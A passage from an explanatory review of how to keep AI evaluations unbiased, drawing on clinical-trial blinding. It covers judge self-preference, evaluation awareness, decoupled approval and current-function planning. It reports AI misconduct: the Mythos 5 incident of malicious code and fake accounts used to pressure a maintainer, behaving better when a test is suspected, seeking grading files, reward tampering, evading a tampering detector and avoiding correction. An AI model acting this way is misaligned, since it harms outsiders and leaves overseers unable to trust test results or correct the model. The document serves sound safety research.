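The improvement is modest, and three of the four judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from hiding the author, since the judges' recognition of their own answers fell by only 1 to 3 points. Replacing words might instead have made the judge's answer worse, but human raters saw no difference in quality, and the judges reacted much less to the same changes when comparing two other models' answers. When the cases where the judge's own answer was right are included, accuracy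 rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, by up to 2.8 points.

A similar approach had mixed results for programs. When GPT-4o had written a correct program and the judge had written a faulty one, rewriting the code in another style raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of correct verdicts from 39% to 50%. It made no difference for Llama 3.1 70B, whose share stayed at 37%.

Mahbub and Feng expected stronger masking to work better, so they had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, which put both answers in the judge's own style. But judges became better at recognising their own answers, and favoured their own wrong answers more often. Even without a difference in style, a judge could still pick the answer it agreed with. That remaining preference is hardly observer bias, because a judge that had no information about authorship would make the same mistake.

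The order of the answers also needs masking. When the researchers in the 2024 study swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Newer and larger models are generally more consistent. Randomising the order keeps this bias from consistently helping one author, but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Panickssery and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, while Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

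Masking is also easier against a judge that has not learned to look for the author. A simple statistical program correctly identified the source of Chae and colleagues' story selections 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even though the models had written none of the sentences. The judges showed no sign of using that pattern. But Panickssery and colleagues needed only 500 training articles to make GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more than 90% accurate at recognising their own summaries. If developers kept training a judge on tasks where knowing the author helped, a mask that worked at first might stop working.

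### Withholding the agent's own account

Agents often submit an explanation along with their work. A developer can withhold it and show the judge only the result, as a trial can keep the treating doctor's opinion from an adjudication committee. Another of Mahbub and Feng's experiments shows why this could matter. They had the judge write an explanation for the competitor's correct choice, and the competitor write one for the judge's wrong choice. The three stronger judges then picked the correct choice more often, while the weaker ones held to their wrong choice more firmly. The choices had not changed, so the explanations must have changed the verdicts.

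Withholding the explanation works best when the judge can check the result independently, for example by running a program. Even then, the program may contain comments that could persuade the judge to accept it, and in medical advice or an essay, any of the words might persuade. A result can also mislead without an explanation. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted incorrect programs even though they could run them.

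The agent's account is also useful, because the reasoning in it can reveal misconduct that the result does not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading both its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. A judge could grade the result first and read the account afterwards, so that the account can lower the grade but not raise it.

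Hiding the author from the judge blocks the observer bias that comes from names and, less reliably, from recognisable style. It doesn't protect against persuasion in the work itself, which is neither observer bias nor performance bias. It also doesn't help if the agent behaved differently because it knew someone would grade it.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, just as an unblinded patient may take better care of himself. If it does, the result will mislead anyone who uses it to predict the agent's behaviour elsewhere, even if the log is accurate and the judge is fair. This is the counterpart of performance bias in clinical trials, and the only kind of blinding that prevents it is blinding the agent.

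The problem is worse in a safety test than in most trials. Developers usually want to know whether one model is safe enough to release, so there is no control group that could cancel out the error.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. Researchers would also need to know how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that figure were also 96%, the suspicion would not help distinguish tests from real work, just as participants' guesses in a drug trial don't help identify who got the drug when nearly everyone in both groups thinks they did.

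How often the suspicion changes what the model does matters more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an audit in which Anthropic tried to measure this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

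As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure therefore shows that the tests are less trustworthy than they look, but not how to correct them. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving the model the same task many times and randomly varying the clues that suggest a test.

### A real target mistaken for part of the test

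An agent can also mistake something real for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

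In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

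If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them, unless the model didn't believe the correction. The belief the model wrote down may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor, and they found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a test, because that suspicion could be why it behaved well.

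AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Both changed from one model to the next, so comparing the models cannot show which explanation is right.

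The incident shows a practical difficulty in blinding an agent. Real internet access makes a test harder to distinguish from ordinary use, but it also means the test can harm outsiders. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests, which makes them safer but probably also easier for the agent to recognise.

### Reasoning about what the grader wants

An agent may study its test without having anything to hide. Volunteers in psychology experiments often work out what the researchers are looking for and adjust their behaviour to match, and an agent may do the same. Psychologists call the clues that allow this "demand characteristics".

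The argument that something similar happens in AI training has four steps:

1. Language models learn from a vast amount of text, including descriptions of how developers train and test language models.
2. A capable model can therefore work out from a task what its grader is likely to reward.
3. No grader measures exactly what its designers want, so an answer aimed at the grader will sometimes score higher than an honest attempt at the task.
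4. Training strengthens whatever scored higher, including the habit of reasoning about the grader.

None of these steps requires the model to want a high score or have a hidden goal. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They compared versions of an experimental model from early and late in training that aimed only to improve its abilities. The share of runs in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. In some runs, it tried to recall similar tests or considered which answer the scoring might reward.

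One reply is that a model with a hidden goal, which researchers call a scheming model, would do the same, studying its tests in order to pass them and keep its goal. The experimental model also looked for files that might contain the grading program, which is easier to read as pursuing a goal than as trying to be a good subject. But in those cases it gave no aim beyond the reward in its reasoning. That fits the demand-characteristics argument somewhat better, though a scheming model might not write its aim down.

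A more sceptical reply is that this is only a sophisticated form of following instructions or pleasing people. Researchers could check by giving a model a rigid, impersonal scoring rule that conflicts with its task. A model that only follows instructions should do the task, while one that aims at the grader should follow the rule. The comparison of the two versions also lacks a control. Training may have made the model write out more of its reasoning on every subject, so the rise from 2.0% to 20.6% doesn't prove that training specifically rewarded reasoning about tests. A better experiment would train otherwise similar models with and without knowledge of how developers grade them.

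Credibly telling a model that it is not in a test could also help separate the explanations. If clues in the task trigger the reasoning about graders, that reasoning should become rarer, while a scheming model might carry on as before. AISI's replays came close to this experiment, but they measured attacks rather than reasoning about graders. Mythos 5 was also pursuing its assigned task, so its persistence doesn't show that it had a hidden goal.

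If a model has a hidden goal, a test it cannot recognise might expose that goal. If it has only learned to tailor its behaviour to graders, a disguised test shows how it behaves when it doesn't expect a test, but doesn't remove the habit. Developers could instead penalise a model for writing about tests in its reasoning, but the model might then learn to reason about them without writing it down, and developers would lose their easiest way of noticing.

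## Decoupled feedback: scoring a separately drawn action

In decoupled feedback, the assessor scores an action or answer drawn at random, independently of what the agent is doing at the time, so an action that sways the assessor usually doesn't raise its own score. This doesn't depend on secrecy, which is useful because an agent can often work out what its developers try to hide from it. In a 2020 experiment in a simulated world, the method reduced tampering to the level that would occur by accident. Its mathematical guarantee covers only tampering that raises all scores equally, and there seems to be no published test of it on a language model.

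### What an agent can learn from corrupt rewards

The idea grew out of the more basic question of whether an agent can learn its task at all when its rewards may be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

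"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can be sure of doing well if there is no limit on how its reward signal may be corrupted. Suppose that a robot can spend each minute in the shower or in the kitchen, and that its sensor always reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The sensor may be right, or it may be wrong in both places, with the shower really worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The robot gets the same readings in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 70 of 100 minutes in the shower, its true score is 70 if the sensor is right and 30 if it is wrong.

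Those two totals add up to 100 however the robot divides its time, while a robot that knew the truth could earn 100 in either case. So in at least one case the robot falls short by 50 points or more, half of the largest possible shortfall. The general proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image of this kind.

Designers therefore have to assume something about the corruption, and assuming that only a few places have faulty sensors isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two places were corrupt, and an agent that was given this limit and tried to allow for it still did almost as badly as possible. Each place is the only source of information about itself, so nothing the robot observes in the kitchen can show whether the sensor in the shower is faulty.

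Feedback about other places solves this problem. Suppose that there are two places and that the sensor is faulty in at most one of them:

| | Reading in place 1 | Reading in place 2 | True values still possible (place 1, place 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading covers only the current place | Place 1 is worth 0 | Place 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each reading covers both places | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

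When each reading covers both places, any other answer would require both sensors to be faulty. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning. They proved that an agent can learn every true reward if, for each place, it can get either a reading from somewhere it knows to be safe or readings from more than twice as many places as could be faulty. With that many readings, the majority must be right. A supervisor could, for example, evaluate the robot's time in the shower once the robot is back in the laboratory.

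This guarantee covers a fault in the place where the robot receives feedback, but not a supervisor who mistakenly thinks that robots should stand in showers and tells the robot so in every room. The readings would then agree and all be wrong, like the scores of doctors who all hope for the same result.

Without outside feedback, an agent can still limit the damage from corrupt rewards by choosing at random among the many places with high observed rewards instead of going to the one with the highest. It then loses no more than about 6% of the reward it could have had, provided that at most 0.1% of places are corrupt, good places are common, and the agent can stay in any place it chooses.

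### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Its answers can still affect the world, so if developers reward it for accurate predictions, it can earn more reward by making predictions that come true because people believe them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle to prevent this. After the oracle has answered, a random draw occasionally "erases" the answer, which means that nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets nothing for it:

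reward = accuracy score if nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise

One suitable accuracy score is minus the squared error. If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an oracle with this score does best to answer 6, the average. Because only unread answers are scored, the best answer is the average outcome if nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point in causal terms, noting that the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing it.

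Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to make 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. A small neural network learned to predict the profits in unread cases with almost no error, but its error in cases where people read the prediction never fell to zero.

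An oracle rewarded for the predictions that people read would have a different best answer for this company, 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, and it would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that this design amounts to ordinary training on examples drawn at random from real use. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme, in which people label a random sample of a system's decisions, chosen only after the system has made them. Because any decision may be labelled, the system cannot behave well only during training.

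One drawback is that the oracle learns only from answers nobody uses. If the draw erases one answer in 100, people have to ask 10,000 questions to give the oracle 100 training examples. The automatic system must also be able to find out the correct answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first could then predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer. The same problem would arise if a competitor ran its own oracle.

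A deeper objection is that the oracle describes a world its users are not in. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, notes that once someone has read an answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Announcing a probability of 0.1 may scare off investors and make 0.1 correct, while announcing 0.9 may make 0.9 correct. An oracle that picks one of these is deciding the company's future. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a range set by a rule that leaves it no choice. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome without any answer to the figure that confirms itself. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

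This objection is more serious for some questions than for others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prove wrong by acting on them. So they need to know what would happen if nobody read the warning. That kind of prediction is much less useful to the founder, whose investors will read the forecast whatever she does.

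### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues extended the idea to agents that take actions as well as answer questions. Their method uses approval, an overseer's rating that takes an action's expected consequences into account. Training can therefore treat each action separately and make actions with high approval more likely.

In their model of corrupt feedback, the agent takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, leading to a new situation *s′*. It also sends the overseer a query *k*, which names an action to rate. The overseer gives a true rating of *k*, but the rating the agent reads may differ, depending on *s′*. For example, after pressing the button that adds 10, the agent reads a rating 10 too high.

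In ordinary training, the query is always the action that the agent has just taken, so an action that inflates the feedback inflates its own rating. One remedy would be to have the overseer rate each action before the agent takes it, when it cannot yet have corrupted anything. But the agent would then have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait, because the agent asks about one action while taking another. The simplest version repeats these steps:

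1. Observe the current situation *s*.
2. Draw an action *a* from the policy. Separately, draw a query *k* from the same policy.
3. Take the action *a*, which leads to the new situation *s′*.
4. Read the feedback on *k*, which *s′* may have corrupted.
5. Adjust the policy's parameters, θ, using the feedback on *k*:

new θ = θ + α × feedback × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

π(*k* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses *k* in situation *s*, and α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make *k* more likely, so high feedback on *k* makes *k* more likely. The action *a* does not appear in the formula. If the algorithm used the same draw for *a* and *k*, it would be an ordinary method called policy gradients.

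### Why the tampering cancels out

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query is about. The button that adds 10 fits this description. The feedback is then the true approval of *k* plus an offset that depends only on *s′*, and the average adjustment splits into two parts:

average of (approval × ∇ log π(*k*)) + average of (offset × ∇ log π(*k*))

The part with the approval is what the agent would learn from feedback that nobody could corrupt. The part with the offset has to vanish for the method to work. The offset depends on the action, and the algorithm drew the query independently of the action, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

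average offset × average of ∇ log π(*k*)

The average of ∇ log π(*k*) over actions drawn from the policy is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and the policy cannot make every action more likely at once. If the policy chooses honest work with probability 0.9 and tampering with probability 0.1, and a single parameter sets these probabilities through the logistic function, then ∇ log π is 0.1 for honest work and −0.9 for tampering. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. An offset that raises the feedback on all queries equally therefore doesn't change the average policy update.

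This argument fails in ordinary training at the step that splits the product, because the query is the action itself. The offset is therefore large exactly when the query is about tampering.

### A worked example

Suppose that honest work earns an approval of 1. Tampering earns 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent reads next. The agent currently tampers half the time, so the four combinations of action and query are equally likely:

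| Action taken | Feedback on a query about honest work | Feedback on a query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training uses only the cases in which the action and the query match. Honest work scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. In decoupled training, honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to do honest work. More tampering raises both averages equally, so honest work always stays 1 ahead. The overseer doesn't need to recognise tampering, only to see that it gets nothing useful done.

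In decoupled training, the average adjustment to the parameter is +0.25 towards honest work, the same as it would be with secure feedback. In ordinary training it is −2.25. But individual adjustments in decoupled training range from −5 to +5.5 (before multiplying by α), so the agent needs many of them before the small average has much effect.

The result changes if tampering inflates only the feedback on queries about tampering. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user that addictive games are good for him, which would raise his opinion of recommending games but not of answering his email. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. In the table, the 11 becomes a 1, and tampering now scores higher, with an average of 5 against 1 for honest work.

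However, whether the agent learns to tamper depends on how often it tampers at the start. If it tampers with probability *p*, queries about tampering earn an average of 10 × *p*, which exceeds 1 only when *p* is above a tenth. An agent that tampers less often than that will on average learn to tamper even less, and one that tampers more often will learn to tamper more. Ordinary training has no such safe range, because the comparison is 10 against 1 however rare tampering is. Uesato and colleagues therefore suspect that decoupling can help even where their assumption fails.

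That protection has limits. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from a tenth to a thousandth. The threshold also assumes that the effect of tampering wears off at once. If the user stays convinced that the games are good for him, he will rate them highly even on days when the assistant doesn't mention them, so it no longer helps that the assistant rarely mentions them.

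### A confounder in the Q-learning version

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest one. Drawing the action and the query independently at each step was not enough here, because the policy changes during training. When the agent favours tampering, it tampers more and asks for feedback on tampering more. Most queries about tampering therefore arrive while the feedback is inflated, which makes tampering look better than it is. The policy is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the query, much like the differences that distort comparisons between blinded and non-blinded trials.

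The correction divides the size of each adjustment by the probability of drawing that query, so rare queries count for more. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Policy gradients don't need this correction because ∇ log π already divides by the query's probability.

Uesato and colleagues tested this with the same numbers as in the worked example, running each method 100 times. With the correction, the agent favoured honest work at least 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling, it never did. They also generated 1,000 small artificial worlds at random. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the overseer's score in all of them, while policy gradients that used approval without decoupling did so in 35%.

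### The apple-collecting experiments

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world without a secure reward channel. The feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own score. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other changes all later ones.

In the main experiment, agents collected apples in this world. Small apples were worth 1 point each. An agent could also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which was worth 10 points and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

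| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
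| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples.

Much of the improvement over standard training came without decoupling. Agents that used ordinary approval had no reason to seek out the blocks, because each action received only its own immediate rating. They tampered when their route to the apples happened to pass a block. Decoupling removed most of this tampering in the policy-gradient version, though the agent's true score hardly changed.

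Decoupling made no useful difference in a second task, where agents collected some objects and avoided others, and the overseer's ratings already penalised tampering. Approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes without decoupling and in 1% to 3% with it, compared with 68% for agents given standard training. Decoupling is therefore most valuable when the overseer cannot recognise tampering, or when opportunities to tamper are close to the ordinary work.

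The researchers also tried the more obvious approach of detecting tampering and punishing it. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability of tampering, subtracted points when its output suggested tampering, and ended the episode if the probability exceeded 50%. The detector missed no episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that it had not seen before and that had never had a reason to evade it. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered without ending the episode in 46% of cases.

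### What the method costs

The ratings in these experiments came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, not from people. The experiments therefore show that decoupling can protect good approval from tampering, but they don't test whether people can provide it.

People would probably find decoupled feedback harder to give than ratings of ordinary behaviour, because they would have to judge actions that the agent didn't take and whose results they never see. Small movements, such as one step to the left, are especially hard to judge. A larger action, such as "fetch the big apple", is easier to rate, but it can involve many small steps, and tampering could be one of them.

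The agents also needed about 100 million steps of experience, each with a rating. At one second per step, rating them all would take a person more than 13 years of full-time work. Learning from approval does not always require this much feedback. Uesato and colleagues cite related methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods did not use decoupling.

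Each result is an average of only two training runs. For most methods, tampering varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the gap between 18% and 6% is probably not due to chance, but it comes from one task in one simulated world.

Even perfect feedback during training doesn't determine how the agent will behave in situations that training didn't cover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish and, once grown, realises that it is strong enough to take the fish. An agent that could not reach its reward mechanism during training may later recognise that mechanism as the source of its past rewards, and behave quite differently once it can control it. The proof for decoupled approval concerns what each update reinforces, so it doesn't rule this out.

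### Random draws instead of hidden information

Blinding fails once the assessor learns the treatment. In decoupled approval, the random draw creates independence that holds even though the overseer knows which action they are rating, and even if the agent knows the whole procedure. In this respect, the method is closer to random allocation than to blinding.

Like random allocation, the method fails if someone can see the next draw in advance. An agent that could see the query before acting could tamper exactly when the query was about tampering, and the offset would no longer cancel. Developers therefore need a counterpart of allocation concealment that prevents the agent from learning or predicting the query until it has acted. The query is much easier to keep secret than a drug's identity, because it has to stay hidden only for a moment.

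Decoupling does not remove observer bias. An overseer who overrates a certain kind of action will do so whether or not the agent takes it, and the agent will learn to take it more often. Blinding cannot remove this bias either, since nobody can rate an action without knowing what it is. Developers could still hide which agent proposed the action.

### Decoupling and language models

Chatbots are a difficult case for this method because their actions are text, which the overseer has to read in order to rate. If the text is misleading or flattering, it influences the overseer as they read it, even if the chatbot sent its user a different reply. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments, who accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, were in this position.

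The method should work better for agents that operate computers than for those that write essays. An overseer can assess the proposal "edit the log of this test" without anyone running the command, so the log stays unchanged. The proposal's wording could still mislead the overseer, but an action is easier to reduce to a plain description than an essay is.

Some recent work on language models uses another way to separate a model's self-assessment from its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two small models perform a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. They measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

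For summaries of news articles, inflation was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, ended up receiving rewards of about 0.95 for summaries with an accuracy of about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when it trained on the external measure without grading itself. On tasks with clear answers, removing the self-grade from the reward left almost no inflation.

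The remaining 0.55 may look worse than it is, because ROUGE, the accuracy measure for summaries, counts words shared with a reference text and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable, because both used the same measure. It shows that a model learns to inflate a grade when the grade raises its reward. But Africa and Ting removed the model's influence by excluding its grade from the reward, which is possible only when a trustworthy external measure exists. Decoupled approval is meant for cases where every available measure can be influenced.

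"Decoupled" can also mean that separate models give the comments and the rewards. *DeepInnovator* (2026) describes a system for training a research agent in which one model comments on drafts and another decides whether the revised draft is better, so the agent cannot earn points by echoing the comments. But the reward model still scores the text that the agent actually submits, so the agent gains if its draft exploits that model's weaknesses.

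Separating the scorer from the agent failed in another way in the *Alignment Tampering* experiments, where independent reward models strengthened a chatbot's habit of mentioning AI because the answers that mentioned AI were better. Decoupled approval would probably have the same problem because it draws its queries from the agent's own policy. If the good options always come with an unwanted habit, the overseer will approve of both.

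Researchers could at least check whether a language model responds to the incentive that counterfactual oracles remove. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that favours predictions that are easy to fulfil should name simple experiments. The researchers would then repeat the question but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. If the preference for simple experiments disappeared, that would suggest the model had been considering its own influence.

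Developers have so far made more use of the other half of decoupled approval, training each action only on its own rating. *MONA* (2025) applies this to language models. The agent then gains nothing by setting up tampering in advance, but an action can still influence its own rating.

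## Removing the incentive to influence the assessor

Designers can set up an agent's planning or training so that it gains nothing by influencing its assessor, even if it is still able to. One way is to judge the agent's plans by the current scoring rule, even if a plan would change that rule. Another is to ignore any benefit that comes through a protected variable, such as a user's tastes. A third is MONA's short-sighted training, which in experiments stopped language models from rigging their own later assessments.

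In a clinical trial, there is no need to remove the drug's own incentive to influence the assessor, because a drug gains nothing from a good result. Sponsors and investigators do gain from one. A sponsor could pay investigators the same whatever the result, but could not change what they hope to find. The designers of an agent, however, choose what its training rewards.

### Drawing an incentive

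A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the score the agent maximises, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means the first may affect the second.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) includes a four-shape diagram that can describe a program that recommends articles and earns a point for each click. A square on the left represents the recommendation, and a diamond on the right represents the clicks. Two circles between them represent how often people use the service and what their tastes are. Arrows run from the square to both circles, and from both circles to the diamond.

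The agent can gain from influencing a variable only if the arrows lead from the square, through that variable, to the diamond. Researchers call such a gain an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment in which the agent can choose its effect on one variable separately from all its other effects. The incentive exists if that choice would matter to the agent's score. Here, the agent's effect on people's tastes would matter, because people with predictable tastes click more often. If the designers remove the arrow from tastes to clicks, the choice no longer matters.

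*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that the test can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, and the effect could be zero. Leaving an arrow out asserts that there is no direct effect, so if the designer has overlooked a real one, the test will wrongly rule out an incentive.

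Removing the arrow from tastes to clicks leaves the arrow from recommendations to tastes in place. Each recommendation may still change what people like, but the agent no longer selects recommendations for that effect because it has no incentive to.

Farquhar and colleagues compare this to protecting files. Making people type "delete" and the name of a folder prevents accidental deletion but does not stop someone who means to delete it. By contrast, removing an incentive guards against deliberate influence but not accidental influence, so it suits cases where accidents are unlikely to do much harm.

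### Judging the future by today's scoring rule

Some agents plan by predicting what will follow each action and adding up the predicted rewards. A reward function, usually a computer program, turns each situation into a reward. If an action would change that program, an ordinary planner counts the higher rewards the changed program will give. A planner that optimises the current reward function scores the whole predicted future with the program in force now:

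ordinary planner: maximise the sum of R(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

current-function planner: maximise the sum of R(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

*S*ₜ is the situation at a future time *t*, Θₜ is the reward function's settings at that time, and Θₖ is its settings at the present time *k*. Rewriting the program changes Θₜ but not Θₖ, so the second planner gets no direct benefit from it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the settings mistakenly give +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Passing the user's square corrects them. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain other squares. Suppose that there are two rocks and one diamond:

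| Planner | What it does | Reward it receives at the end | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, allowing for later changes to its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignoring later changes to its behaviour | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

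The second planner doesn't inflate its reward, but it resists correction by keeping away from the user. It predicts that after a correction it would collect the diamond instead of the rocks, which would score badly under the current settings.

The third planner can be corrected because it falsely assumes that it will keep following today's settings even if they change. This gives it no reason to avoid the user or change the settings itself. It sets off for the rocks, passes the user on the way, and then makes a new plan with the corrected settings.

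One drawback is that the planner may push rocks into the goal area and have to push them out again after a correction. Another is that it has no reason to protect its settings from accidents or outsiders. Developers may also get one kind of agent or the other without meaning to, because some common learning algorithms seem to take later changes into account and others seem to ignore them.

The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate, even when the gain is measured by the current function.

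When the assessor is a person, nobody can directly compute how they would judge an imagined future, so designers would have to build a model of what the person wants and keep it fixed while the agent plans. A personal assistant with such a model gains nothing by making its user easier to please. But it will ignore a genuine change of mind until someone updates the model. It can also exploit any mistake in the model, because current-function planning stops the agent from gaining by changing the scoring rule but doesn't correct errors in the rule.

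It also doesn't protect the evidence. In another version of the example, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. Today's reward function will score those pictures as diamonds, just as an adjudication committee with sound rules can reach the wrong verdict from a doctored file. One remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, since an agent that stuck the pictures there has enough information to know they aren't diamonds. This works only if the designers can read the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

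Everitt and colleagues also analyse a design that uses the reward function the user would have provided if the agent had behaved in some fixed, harmless way, such as going to the user and waiting. The agent's actual behaviour cannot change that hypothetical function, but the agent can still gain by finding out what the function would have been, perhaps by questioning the user more forcefully than the user would like.

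These are all arguments about what an idealised planner could gain under stated assumptions, not experiments with trained agents. Everitt and colleagues describe practical algorithms and tests as the next step.

### Excluding effects that pass through a protected variable

Some things are hard to score at all. Few people would trust a company to write down which political opinions its users should hold, yet a recommendation program may gain by changing them. A path-specific objective removes the gain without requiring anyone to say which opinions are best. In outline, the agent plans as follows:

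1. The designers choose a variable to protect.
2. The agent predicts how that variable would develop by default, without reference to the action it is considering.
3. For each possible action, it calculates the total reward as if the protected variable followed this default course while everything else responded to the action.
4. It takes the action with the highest total.

The default can be the variable's present value, its usual trend, or the course it would take under some trusted policy.

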